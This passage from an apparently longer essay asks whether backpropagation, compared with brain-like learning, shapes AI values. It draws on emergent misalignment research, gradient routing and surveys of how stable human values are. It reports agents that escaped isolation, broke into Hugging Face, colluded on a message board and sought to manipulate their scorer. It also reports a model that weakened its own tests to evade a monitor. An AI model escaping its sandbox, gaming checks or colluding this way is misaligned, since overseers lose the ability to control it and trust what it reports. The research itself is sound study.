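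ΔV(s) = α · (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The desire changes only when things turn out better or worse than expected, and Byrnes considers this a much cruder mechanism than computing a gradient for every weight.

But gradient descent may not remove the plan either. If a weight that supports the plan makes no difference to the error in training, then ∂E/∂w is zero and the formula doesn't change that weight. Developers often shrink all weights slightly at each step, which might gradually remove the plan, but not if the plan helps the model earn reward. Engineers also commonly use backpropagation to carry temporal-difference errors through a network. The difference Byrnes describes is therefore mostly in the error signal, and a system could have it without changing how it uses that signal to update its weights.

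Much of the rest of the dispute is about data. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. They then placed the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes, and the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an enormous number of odd goals would also have fit the new data. This is good evidence that gradient training favours natural generalizations over bizarre ones, and that a small change in data can decide between two natural ones.

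How many bits it takes to specify a goal depends on the concepts the learner already has. Specifying "be honest" takes fewer bits for a network trained on millions of conversations about lying than for one with random weights. Pretraining on human text could therefore make humanlike goals simpler to specify without any change to the learning rule. It would do the same for greed, revenge and the goals of scheming AIs in science fiction.

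Premise 3 of the main argument, that the effect of the learning rule reaches values, therefore has little support from either camp. A direct test would train networks by several rules on mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, then move the cheese elsewhere and compare whether the networks pursue the cheese or the corner. If equally skilled networks chose differently depending on the rule, the rule would be affecting something like a value. The training data would explain the difference if the choice varied only with where the cheese was placed in training.

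### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards. The incident is unusually useful for studying the agents' motives because investigators could read what the agents wrote to themselves as they worked.

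*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used an improvised message board joined the attack. Of 100 that joined in the busiest period, 97 gave interest in the program that would score their work as a reason, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. An AI model assigned these labels, and METR did not check them closely. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this very rarely stopped them.

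OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR puts more emphasis on their interest in the scorer, because many agents were already convinced that their task was impossible and wanted to learn how to pass anyway. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing result. METR also found that some agents gave up their own chances of passing to gather information for the others, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective", so a wish for their own high score doesn't fully explain their behavior.

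OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes they generalized from this to using unofficial channels, which training then sometimes rewarded.

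Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that developers wanted capable, obedient agents and got something else. Belrose and Pope can answer that the agents did what their training had rewarded, which is what their view predicts. The motives also don't look especially alien, since people cheat on impossible tests, help their friends cheat and go along with a group they have just joined. The agents' deception was aimed at an automated scorer, and when they reasoned about tampering with records, METR saw no sign that they meant to fool people. This is different from scheming in Carlsmith's sense, where a model behaves well in training to hide a goal it will pursue later. The agents' behaviour still counts against the claim that deep learning generalizes the way people want, since one of their most consistent habits was to look for ways around what people wanted.

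The situation also had a large influence, and as with Milgram's participants, the same dispositions produced very different conduct in different settings. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. When OpenAI later ran hacking tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

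We cannot tell from the incident whether the learning rule contributed. Cheating earned reward, so almost any effective learning rule could have strengthened it, including one like the brain's. To isolate the rule's effect, OpenAI would have had to train a second model with a different rule on the same tasks, with the same loopholes. OpenAI plans to change the data and the reward by adding examples of safe conduct earlier in training and penalizing exploits more consistently. If this works without a change in the learning rule, it will show that the objective and data can correct such behaviour. A different rule might still have made the cheating spread more or less widely from the same rewards.

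## Does narrow training spread further in gradient-trained networks than in people?

OpenAI's agents earned rewards for cheating on some tasks and then looked for ways to cheat on others. People often seem to limit their wrongdoing to one part of their lives. A salesman may mislead his customers but be honest with his wife. The learning rule might explain the difference. Backpropagation sends an error to every weight in a network, so learning to cheat on one task could change behavior on all the others, whereas local plasticity changes only the synapses that took part.

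Checking this explanation requires measuring spread, which here means the change in behaviour on inputs that were not part of training. Spread can be desirable, as when parents praise a girl for admitting she broke a cup and hope she will also admit to breaking a window.

### What one step of learning does elsewhere

Suppose a network gives the output f(x) for an input x, and the correct answer is y. The error signal is δ = f(x) − y. If the error is half the square of δ, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

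Δw = −η · δ · ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output for x. The output for a new input x′ depends on the same weights, so it changes too. Multiplying each weight's change by that weight's effect on f(x′), and adding up the results, gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · δ · [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)]

The bracketed term measures the overlap between the two inputs. It is large if the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, and zero if the inputs rely on different weights or the effects cancel out.

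In the two-weight network described earlier, which multiplies its inputs by a and b and adds the results, the gradient for an input is simply the input itself. If both weights start at zero and the network takes one step of size 0.1 on the example (2, 1) with the answer 5, a rises by 1 and b by 0.5. The outputs then change as follows:

| Input | Overlap with (2, 1) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
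| (2, 1) | 5 | +2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

The error changed both weights, but the output for (1, −2) stayed the same. People call backpropagation's error "global" because of which weights it can reach. An error can be global in this sense without changing many weights or much behaviour.

The spread ratio is the change at the new input divided by the change at the trained one, and it doesn't depend on the step size or the error. For (0, 1), the ratio is 0.2 under gradient descent, 0.33 under the rule that moves both weights equally, and zero under the rule that changes only the most influential weight. So the learning rule can affect spread, but a rule other than backpropagation may spread a lesson either more or less than backpropagation does.

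### The same calculation for a local rule

A three-factor rule also produces spread. Let hⱼ be the activity of a sending neuron, g(yᵢ) a factor that depends on the receiving neuron's activity, and M the broadcast signal. If M arrives while the synapse's temporary mark lasts, the synapse changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η · M · hⱼ · g(yᵢ)

In a new situation, this synapse matters to the choice in proportion to h′ⱼ · b′ᵢ, where h′ⱼ is the sending neuron's activity there and b′ᵢ is the receiving neuron's influence on the choice. Adding up over all the synapses in a layer gives

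Δf(x′) ≈ η · M · [Σ hⱼh′ⱼ] · [Σ g(yᵢ)b′ᵢ]

The sum over the sending neurons measures how much the two situations activate the same neurons. If the broken cup and the broken window activate many of the same neurons in the girl's brain, rewarding her for honesty about the cup will usually affect what she does about the window.

For one layer of a network, backpropagation gives almost the same formula. The error signal −δ replaces M, and each receiving unit's influence on the trained output, bᵢ, replaces g(yᵢ). The sum over the sending units is identical. Plain backpropagation also doesn't change a connection whose sending unit is silent, so it is wrong to say that backpropagation changes every connection while brain learning changes only those that took part.

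The rules differ in the sum over the receiving neurons. On the trained input, backpropagation makes this a sum of squares, so a small step always moves the output in the right direction. A broadcast signal doesn't guarantee this, and a brain that relied on it alone might generalize more haphazardly.

In one simulation, a local rule behaved as the formula predicts. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* describes a network that learns by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order and timing of two neurons' firing determine how the synapse between them changes. The researchers varied how many elements two sequences shared and how long the network practised one before switching to the other. Learning one sequence could help or harm the other, depending on the combination of these two factors.

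The formulas describe a single small step. The gradients and activity patterns change over thousands of steps, so early overlap is only a guide to the result of long training.

### How many weights training changes

Reinforcement learning by backpropagation can appear to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Repeating the reinforcement learning while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced nearly the same model.

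Later measurements make the finding less striking. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test of whether a weight had changed and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they increased the step size, most of the previously unchanged weights changed.

Rounding is part of the reason so few weights change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. But models usually use a compact number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the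 weights in which these steps add up, but many never add up to enough to affect the model's output. The paper also cites a finding that the effect disappears when training uses the more precise format throughout.

Even if training really did change only a few weights, that wouldn't keep its effects narrow. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in nearly every layer. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting weights on different data, and found that the sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance. In the comparison described earlier, evolution strategies, which broadcast a single score, changed far more of a model's weights than backpropagation did. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to both the learning rule and how far a lesson will spread.

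### From insecure code to harmful advice

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of unwanted spread in language models. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025 and published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

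One later example of such code checks whether a web address belongs to a company. Its pattern contains a full stop that matches any character, so it would also accept an address like evilxmycompany.com. The code contains nothing about harming people in other ways.

Training on secure code did not produce the broad effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational, even though that code still had the flaws. What spreads therefore seems to depend on why the assistant is writing bad code. A learning rule alone can't supply that information, which has to come from the text and from what the model learned about such situations in pretraining.

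Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models also became broadly misaligned after learning, through reinforcement learning, to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. This experiment resembles the history of OpenAI's agents more closely than the insecure code experiment does, since nobody gave OpenAI's agents examples of cheating to copy.

#### Predicting where the harm will appear

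If overlap explains emergent misalignment, a model should give more misaligned answers to questions that it represents as similar to its training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each prompt was from the average activity for the training prompts. After training, they had another model score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

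Across 12 combinations of model and training data, greater distance was associated with less harm (average rank correlation −0.73). Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07. The distance measure is close to the sum over sending neurons, which compares patterns of activity, but it isn't the overlap in the formula.

The correlation probably makes single answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best result from any layer of the network. Their automated judge's scores correlated at about 0.6 with human scores. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random symbols to the end of a question, which could considerably change how harmful the answers were. A predictor that used both direction and distance did better, with correlations of 0.33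 to 0.75 for added symbols and for rewordings.

The format of the training examples also mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, it produced about half as much misalignment on average. We would expect this from the overlap formula, because most of the test questions resemble requests for advice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in how training changed the network's activity. The more its activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions before training, the more similarly the two shifted. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for randomly chosen directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

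#### A character or a collection of habits

One popular explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona, and the persona vectors described earlier seem to support it. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The fine-tuned models were most harmful near their training data. The prompted models' harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the insecure code, as one would expect of a character that stays the same across subjects.

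They also tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave coherent, misaligned answers 4.48% of the time on the questions Betley and colleagues had used. Removing the direction of activity associated with its own misalignment lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both kinds of training had activated the same evil character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

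A persona could still contribute, since the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar. But the data fit a family of related habits at least as well as a single persona, and that explanation is close to shard theory.

#### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or to give bad advice in general. Zhang and colleagues cite Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models learn the broad lesson much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

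The two-weight network shows how narrow training can spread. Suppose the developer wants the answer for (2, 1) to be 5 and the answer for (0, 1) to stay at zero. Only the weights (2.5, 0) do both. Gradient descent stops at the weights (2, 1), which are a smaller change in Euclidean distance, and the answer for (0, 1) rises to 1. Adding (0, 1) with the answer 0 to the training data would produce the narrow solution.

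Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the step size rose and fell during training. They trained one model on risky financial advice under several of these schedules, then looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest such advantage was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. On the original 24 questions it was 16 to 17 points, but they attribute most of that to the small number of questions. Training loss, the error on the financial advice, predicted broad behaviour much better than the schedule did.

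This is some evidence for the sceptics. But every run used backpropagation, so the experiment can't show whether a different learning rule would have led to a narrower solution. The training used LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and changes only a small set of added ones. The harm still spread broadly, which is further reason not to judge how far training spreads by the number of weights it changes.

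#### Doubts about the effect

Some of the misalignment that follows narrow training may come from forgetting rather than from learning bad values. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum. Answers that users had voted down caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Models wouldn't learn malice from good chemistry answers, so the training may have made them forget some of their earlier safety training, much as evolution strategies lowered HellaSwag scores.

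The effect can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent reversal depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers made the lengths comparable, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct. The paper concludes that superficial features of the data can strongly affect whether the harm seems permanent.

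Broad misalignment can occur without any change to a model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put harmful answers into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations to continue or in other forms, such as evidence or tool output. In one Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised misalignment on unrelated questions by 30 to 32 percentage points. Several other models showed no such difference. Because the weights stayed the same, a learning rule can't directly explain this spread, though earlier training must have made the Gemini model respond to demonstrations this way.

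### Confining what a network learns

Engineers can limit spread without giving up backpropagation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some gradients according to the example that produced them. In the simplest version, each weight changes by

Δw = −η · m(x) · ∂E/∂w

where m(x) is 1 if the example x may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The network can still use all its weights to produce an answer, but each kind of example changes only the part that the developer has assigned to it.

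Cloud and colleagues tried a related version on a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one of the many numbers that carry information between the middle layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had never routed those words. They call this absorption. It is also a form of spread, but it gathers related material in a known place.

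Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a similar method to collect a model's knowledge of biology in a few chosen weights, which they then set to zero. In another experiment, with English and Spanish stories, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the weights for English. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

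*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to cheating. Alex Turner, who co-founded shard theory, worked on this paper and the original. In the 2026 paper, an 8-billion-weight model played Countdown and had to supply its own test of whether its answer was right, so it could cheat by weakening the test. An automated monitor caught tests that always passed but missed the other ways of weakening the test.

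When the researchers penalized every answer the monitor caught, the model stopped using that trick. It learned instead to remove the rule that each number may be used only once, and did so in about 26% of its answers, though a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

Ward and colleagues then added two sets of weights to the model. Answers that the monitor flagged could change only one set, which the researchers deleted after training, while other answers could change both. They also trained the set they kept on separate programming problems where cheating was impossible. Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards the rate was close to zero, even for tricks the monitor couldn't detect, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained the model without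 restricting which weights the flagged answers could change, it still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion.

These experiments suggest that wide spread isn't a fixed property of backpropagation, because the researchers still used backpropagation to compute the gradients and changed only which weights to update. But a developer has to identify at least some of the bad examples, and routing kept the cheating out of the finished model only because the researchers deleted the part that had learned it, which a person can't do with a bad habit.

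### Transfer and interference in people

People also carry lessons from one task to another. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and artificial networks the same kinds of task in the same order, first task A, then task B, then A again. When the tasks were similar, both learned B faster but did worse when they returned to A.

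The networks learned B faster by adapting their existing representations, but this overwrote part of what they had learned about A. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports a similar trade-off in brains and networks, with the most interference when two tasks were alike but not identical. A network whose tasks varied along unrelated dimensions was unaffected by the tasks' structural similarity, as the formula predicts when overlap is zero.

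People in Holton and colleagues' experiment also differed from one another. "Lumpers" got more help with task B from its similarity to task A, but learning B interfered more with what they knew about A. "Splitters" kept the tasks apart, which protected their knowledge of A but gave them less help with B. This variation counts against any simple claim that lessons spread less in brains than in networks.

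#### Learning in blocks

People and networks differ more clearly in how the order of practice affects them. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes an experiment in which people read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. Each story began in one of two cafés, and the café determined how events tended to unfold, though readers weren't told this. They learned better when the stories from each café came in long blocks than when the two kinds alternated.

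Models that used a single set of knowledge for both cafés did the opposite. They did almost perfectly when the stories alternated, but when the stories came in blocks, each block overwrote what they had learned from the last. People probably do better with blocks because blocks help them notice that the cafés work differently and then store what they learn about each one separately. Whether blocks help may depend on the skill, since there is some evidence that short, alternating practice makes memories of movements more stable.

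A brain could achieve this separation with local plasticity. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* proposes that the brain learns which neurons to use in each context through a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. If the cafés then activate different neurons, learning about one interferes less with what was learned about another. Gradient routing achieves something similar when a developer supplies the labels. The difference between people and networks would then lie in how they divide up their experience, and a developer could add a mechanism for doing this to a network that still learned by backpropagation.

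Fine-tuning on harmful examples happens in one long block. A model trained only on insecure code sees no ordinary conversations in between, and nothing in its training marks the code as a special assignment, whereas the salesman goes home to his family every evening. Mixing ordinary examples into a model's training might therefore reduce the spread, if they differ clearly enough from the harmful ones for the model to learn when each kind of conduct applies.

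#### Small lies and larger ones

Tests of memory and prediction do not show whether moral lessons spread in the same way in people. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarises an experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), in which people estimated how much money was in jars of pennies. In some conditions they could benefit from giving a false estimate. Their self-serving lies grew over the course of the experiment, while activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, fell. A larger fall from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the following trial.

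This is escalation within a single task. To show spread to other behavior, the researchers would have had to test whether people who had lied about pennies were then more likely to lie about a broken cup or be unkind to a stranger. Similarly, a model that wrote worse and worse code but stayed polite to its users would not count as emergently misaligned.

Good conduct in one situation might also make bad conduct elsewhere more likely. Psychologists call this moral licensing. For example, someone who has just given to charity might feel entitled to be selfish. If the effect is real, it resembles what happened in the two-weight network, where the output for the input (−1, 0) moved in the opposite direction to the output for the trained input. But it could equally come from people reasoning about what they deserve, with little lasting change in their values.

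The salesman is a weak comparison for a similar reason. He may lie to customers because he earns a commission on every sale, and stop at home because lying there would gain him nothing. His job has changed his incentives, which tells us little about whether lying at work has changed his values. The nearest AI equivalent is a model that deceives customers when its instructions tell it to protect revenue and answers honestly without those instructions. A model that developers have retrained on thousands of bad answers is a poor match for him, because its behavior changed through training rather than in response to an incentive.

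### A fair comparison

A fair test would train people and language models on the same task. Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to give bad financial advice to fictional customers, with no extra pay for doing it well. Another group would give the same advice after being told it would help people learn to spot mistakes, as in the educational version of the insecure-code experiment. Language models would receive the same examples and explanations, and the same proportion of unrelated conversations.

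Training would continue until the people and the models had changed their financial advice by the same amount, rather than for a fixed number of examples, because a model may need many more examples than a person to learn the same habit. Both would then face several hundred choices unrelated to money, including some where dishonesty would go unnoticed. For each choice, the researchers would divide the change in conduct by the change in financial advice, and see how quickly this ratio fell as the situations became less similar to the training. They could ask people how alike two situations seemed, and measure similarity in the models from their internal activity.

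A slower fall in the models would mean that the lesson had spread further in them. It still wouldn't show that the learning rule was the cause, because the adults' years of experience also differ from the models' pretraining. To isolate the rule, researchers would also have to train copies of one model on the bad advice using different learning rules, as in the test proposed earlier with Countdown. If the lesson spread equally far in all the copies but less far in the volunteers, they would have to look for the cause in what the volunteers already knew, or in how people separate one part of life from another.

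## Why adult values stay stable, and what that suggests for AI that keeps learning

The volunteers in such a test would have values that had taken decades to form. Psychologists measure how firmly adults keep their values by asking the same people the same questions years apart. Most of these surveys use Shalom Schwartz's circular model of values, mentioned earlier. It includes benevolence (care for the people one is close to), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), power, security, and stimulation (the wish for excitement).

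### Rank and average

People's values can change while their ranking relative to one another stays the same. If everyone in a town cared slightly less about excitement each year, the average would fall, but the people who cared most at the start would still care most at the end. Psychologists measure how well people keep their places using the correlation between two surveys, called rank-order stability. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and about 0 if the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

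Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last. With this many people, chance could move the 12-year figure for any one value by only about 0.04 in either direction. The youngest generation changed most:

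| Generation | Rank-order stability over 12 years, average of nine values | Rank-order stability of benevolence | Stability of a person's own order of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Baby boomers | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Generation X | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Millennials | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The last column shows how closely a person's ranking of the nine values in 2020 matched their own ranking in 2008.

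A correlation of 0.44 looks low, but most of the gap between it and 1 is already there after a year. Surveys one year apart correlated at 0.54 on average, and surveys three years apart at 0.53. Real change would build up over time, so much of the gap is probably noise, as when people tick a slightly different box on a different day. A simple model separates the two:

r(t) = ρ · sᵗ

Here r(t) is the correlation after t years, ρ is the correlation we would see if only survey noise lowered it, and s is the correlation between people's true values from one year to the next. The Dutch surveys were two years apart on average. Fitting the model to correlations of 0.53 at two years and 0.44 at twelve gives a ρ of about 0.55 and an s of about 0.98. True values would then correlate at about 0.8 over the 12 years. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that values change at a steady rate and that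 every survey is equally noisy.

Other surveys found broadly similar stability. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start, and found a rank-order stability of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and describe their priorities as highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), which were most stable at age 50 and less so afterwards. A systematic review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, covers 25 adult samples and reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events.

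Average values do change, though mostly among the young. In 2008 Dutch Millennials valued stimulation far more than the oldest generation did, but about two-thirds of that gap closed in 12 years, according to Leijen and colleagues' statistical model. Millennials also valued benevolence less at first, then caught up. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used longer German records and concluded, against the usual view, that values keep developing in adulthood, only more slowly than before. Few other researchers have followed people long enough to check, since most longitudinal evidence covers three years or less, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

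These surveys all record what people say matters to them, which is connected to but different from a value in the sense used here, an influence on choice. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) cite their earlier finding that the importance people gave to tradition correlated with an index of their behaviour two years later. The correlation was 0.66 among those who cared about tradition most and 0.20 among those who cared least. But a value can be stable over time without being robust. A man could have given kindness the same high rating in 1961 and 1973 and still have gone up to 450 volts in Milgram's obedience experiment.

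### Migration, parenthood and war

Moving to another country changes nearly every part of a person's life at once. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, recruited 418 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and analysed the 151 who stayed and answered all three surveys over 18 months. The overall difference between the migrants' values and those of British people of similar age shrank by about half. Only two single values changed reliably. The scores below show how far each value stood above or below a person's average for all values:

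| Group | Power | Self-direction (independence in thought and action) |
|---|---|---|
| People in Poland | −0.67 | 0.24 |
| Migrants soon after arrival | −1.39 | 0.41 |
| The same migrants 18 months later | −1.08 | 0.66 |
| People in Britain | −0.93 | 0.48 |

The Polish migrants arrived in Britain caring less about power than either Poles or Britons, so when they came to care more about it, they moved towards both populations' values. Bardi and colleagues read this as a move towards British values, but the migrants may have been returning to normal after an unusual few months. They also came to value self-direction more than Britons do, which adopting British values doesn't explain well either, though Bardi and colleagues suggest that newcomers may overdo it in trying to fit in.

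Evidence about parenthood is more limited. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* cites Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018), who found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values.

War can change people's values quickly. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* summarises a study of young Israelis during the 2006 war in Lebanon. Power, tradition and security became more important to them, and benevolence and universalism less so. The same article describes Finnish adolescents who valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the effect soon faded. The Israeli shifts fit a pattern found in four longitudinal studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change*. When one value gains importance, compatible values gain slightly and conflicting ones lose. So a threat that makes people want security may also make them care less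 about strangers, even if nobody has tried to persuade them to.

### Steady values in a changing brain

Most of these values hold even though the brain keeps changing. Synapses form and disappear throughout adult life, and in parts of the mouse cortex the neurons that are active during a familiar task change over weeks while the animal performs as well as before. So a value probably doesn't depend on particular synapses keeping the same strengths. The two-weight network likewise kept its trained answer when its weights changed randomly, but its answer to (0, 1) changed because nothing was checking it. If brains drift in a similar way, something has to keep an adult's values in place.

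#### Synapses that harden

Some theorists propose that synapses harden with use. In their models, a synapse has hidden levels as well as a strength. Experiences that confirm its present strength push it to deeper levels, where it is less likely to change. If each contrary experience changes a synapse with probability q, the chance that it survives n of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A synapse has about a 0.5% chance of staying unchanged through 50 contrary experiences if q is 0.1, and a 95% chance if q is 0.001. A brain whose synapses were all this hard to change could barely learn anything new, so the models also include synapses that change more easily.

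If people act most often on the values they care about most, synapse hardening predicts that those values will be the most stable. Lake and colleagues found roughly this when they surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits. For the value of having power through wealth, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Most of the 20 values followed this pattern, but traits did not. Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it, but they did not test this. Even if it does, the cause could be habit or self-image rather than synapse hardening.

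Benevolence, or caring about others, was an exception, with a correlation of 0.50 at the 20th percentile, 0.59 in the middle and 0.50 at the 80th. Lake and colleagues think social norms may be the reason, since people expect kindness even from those who don't especially value it. That would support the earlier objection to premise 4, that people's surroundings may keep their conduct steady under almost any learning rule.

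Of these explanations, hardening depends most directly on the learning rule, because it determines how much a synapse changes after an experience. It could stabilise values in a brain that otherwise learned by something close to backpropagation.

#### Replay

Replay could stabilise values by mixing old experience with new. In a common account, the hippocampus stores recent episodes and replays them, so the cortex learns from them gradually, alongside older memories. A woman who starts a job where everyone exaggerates would keep learning from earlier occasions when honesty served her well.

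The two-weight network shows that replay protects the behaviour the learner rehearses, but other behaviour may change as a result. The network starts with weights a = 2 and b = 1, and now has to learn that the answer to (1, 0) is 3. Training on this example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, so the answer to the old example, (2, 1), goes from 5 to 7. Training on both examples together gets both right, with a = 3 and b = −1. But the answer to (0, 1), which was in neither example, goes from 1 to −1.

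Replay changes what data the learner sees and in what order, so it would work with many learning rules. The evidence for it comes mainly from memory and navigation, and the idea that people replay moral experience in a way that preserves their values is a guess. The readers learned best when stories from each café came in long blocks. This shows that people can avoid interference without alternating old and new material, though replay between the blocks might have helped them.

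#### Rewards that stay much the same

Byrnes's steering subsystem suggests a simpler explanation. If its inborn circuits make pain unpleasant and company pleasant at both 20 and 60, each new year of learning leads a person towards much the same values. The learned part of the brain could even lose some of what it had learned and relearn it from the same rewards. This explanation would work with any rule for learning effectively from reward.

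Some patients on dopamine agonists develop compulsions, which suggests that a sudden change in the reward signal can disrupt behaviour that had been steady for decades. The surveys are harder to interpret. Young adults' falling interest in stimulation could mean that novelty becomes less rewarding with age, or that people with jobs and children learn the downsides of seeking it. A survey that also measured how people respond to rewards could help distinguish these explanations, but none of the surveys above did.

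### People who choose where they learn

Someone who cares about helping others may study psychology, make friends who feel the same, and then be rewarded for being kind. Bardi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university. In their first month, the psychology students already gave more importance to benevolence and universalism, and less to power, than the business students did. Applicants to the two subjects differed in the same way 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so the teaching couldn't have caused the difference. In the two years after the students' first month, neither group as a whole moved significantly further toward the values of its future profession.

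The results for police recruits were similar. Their values already suited police work when training began, and training did not improve the fit. Many people dropped out of these studies, and the comparisons can't prove that values caused the choice of career, because personality might influence both. Still, if people generally settle where their values already fit, some of the stability in the surveys exists because their circumstances seldom challenge those values.

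Values showed signs of changing in students whose career plans did not fit their subject. Psychology students who were considering a lucrative career by their final year had come to care less about benevolence. Bardi and colleagues could not tell whether the career plans caused the change in values or resulted from it.

Choosing one's surroundings depends on being able to choose and on the choices having lasting effects on what one learns, not on the learning rule. Migrants' values changed more than those of students or recruits, perhaps because people who change only their job can still pursue their other values at home.

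People can also defend their values deliberately. In shard theory's example, the adult refuses an electrode in her brain because she foresees what she would come to want. An honest accountant might turn down a job at a crooked firm for the same reason, or argue with herself whenever a small fraud begins to look harmless. Bardi and colleagues add that values are hard to change because they connect to many of a person's other beliefs. A person who gave up honesty would have to revise her opinion of her friends, her past and herself.

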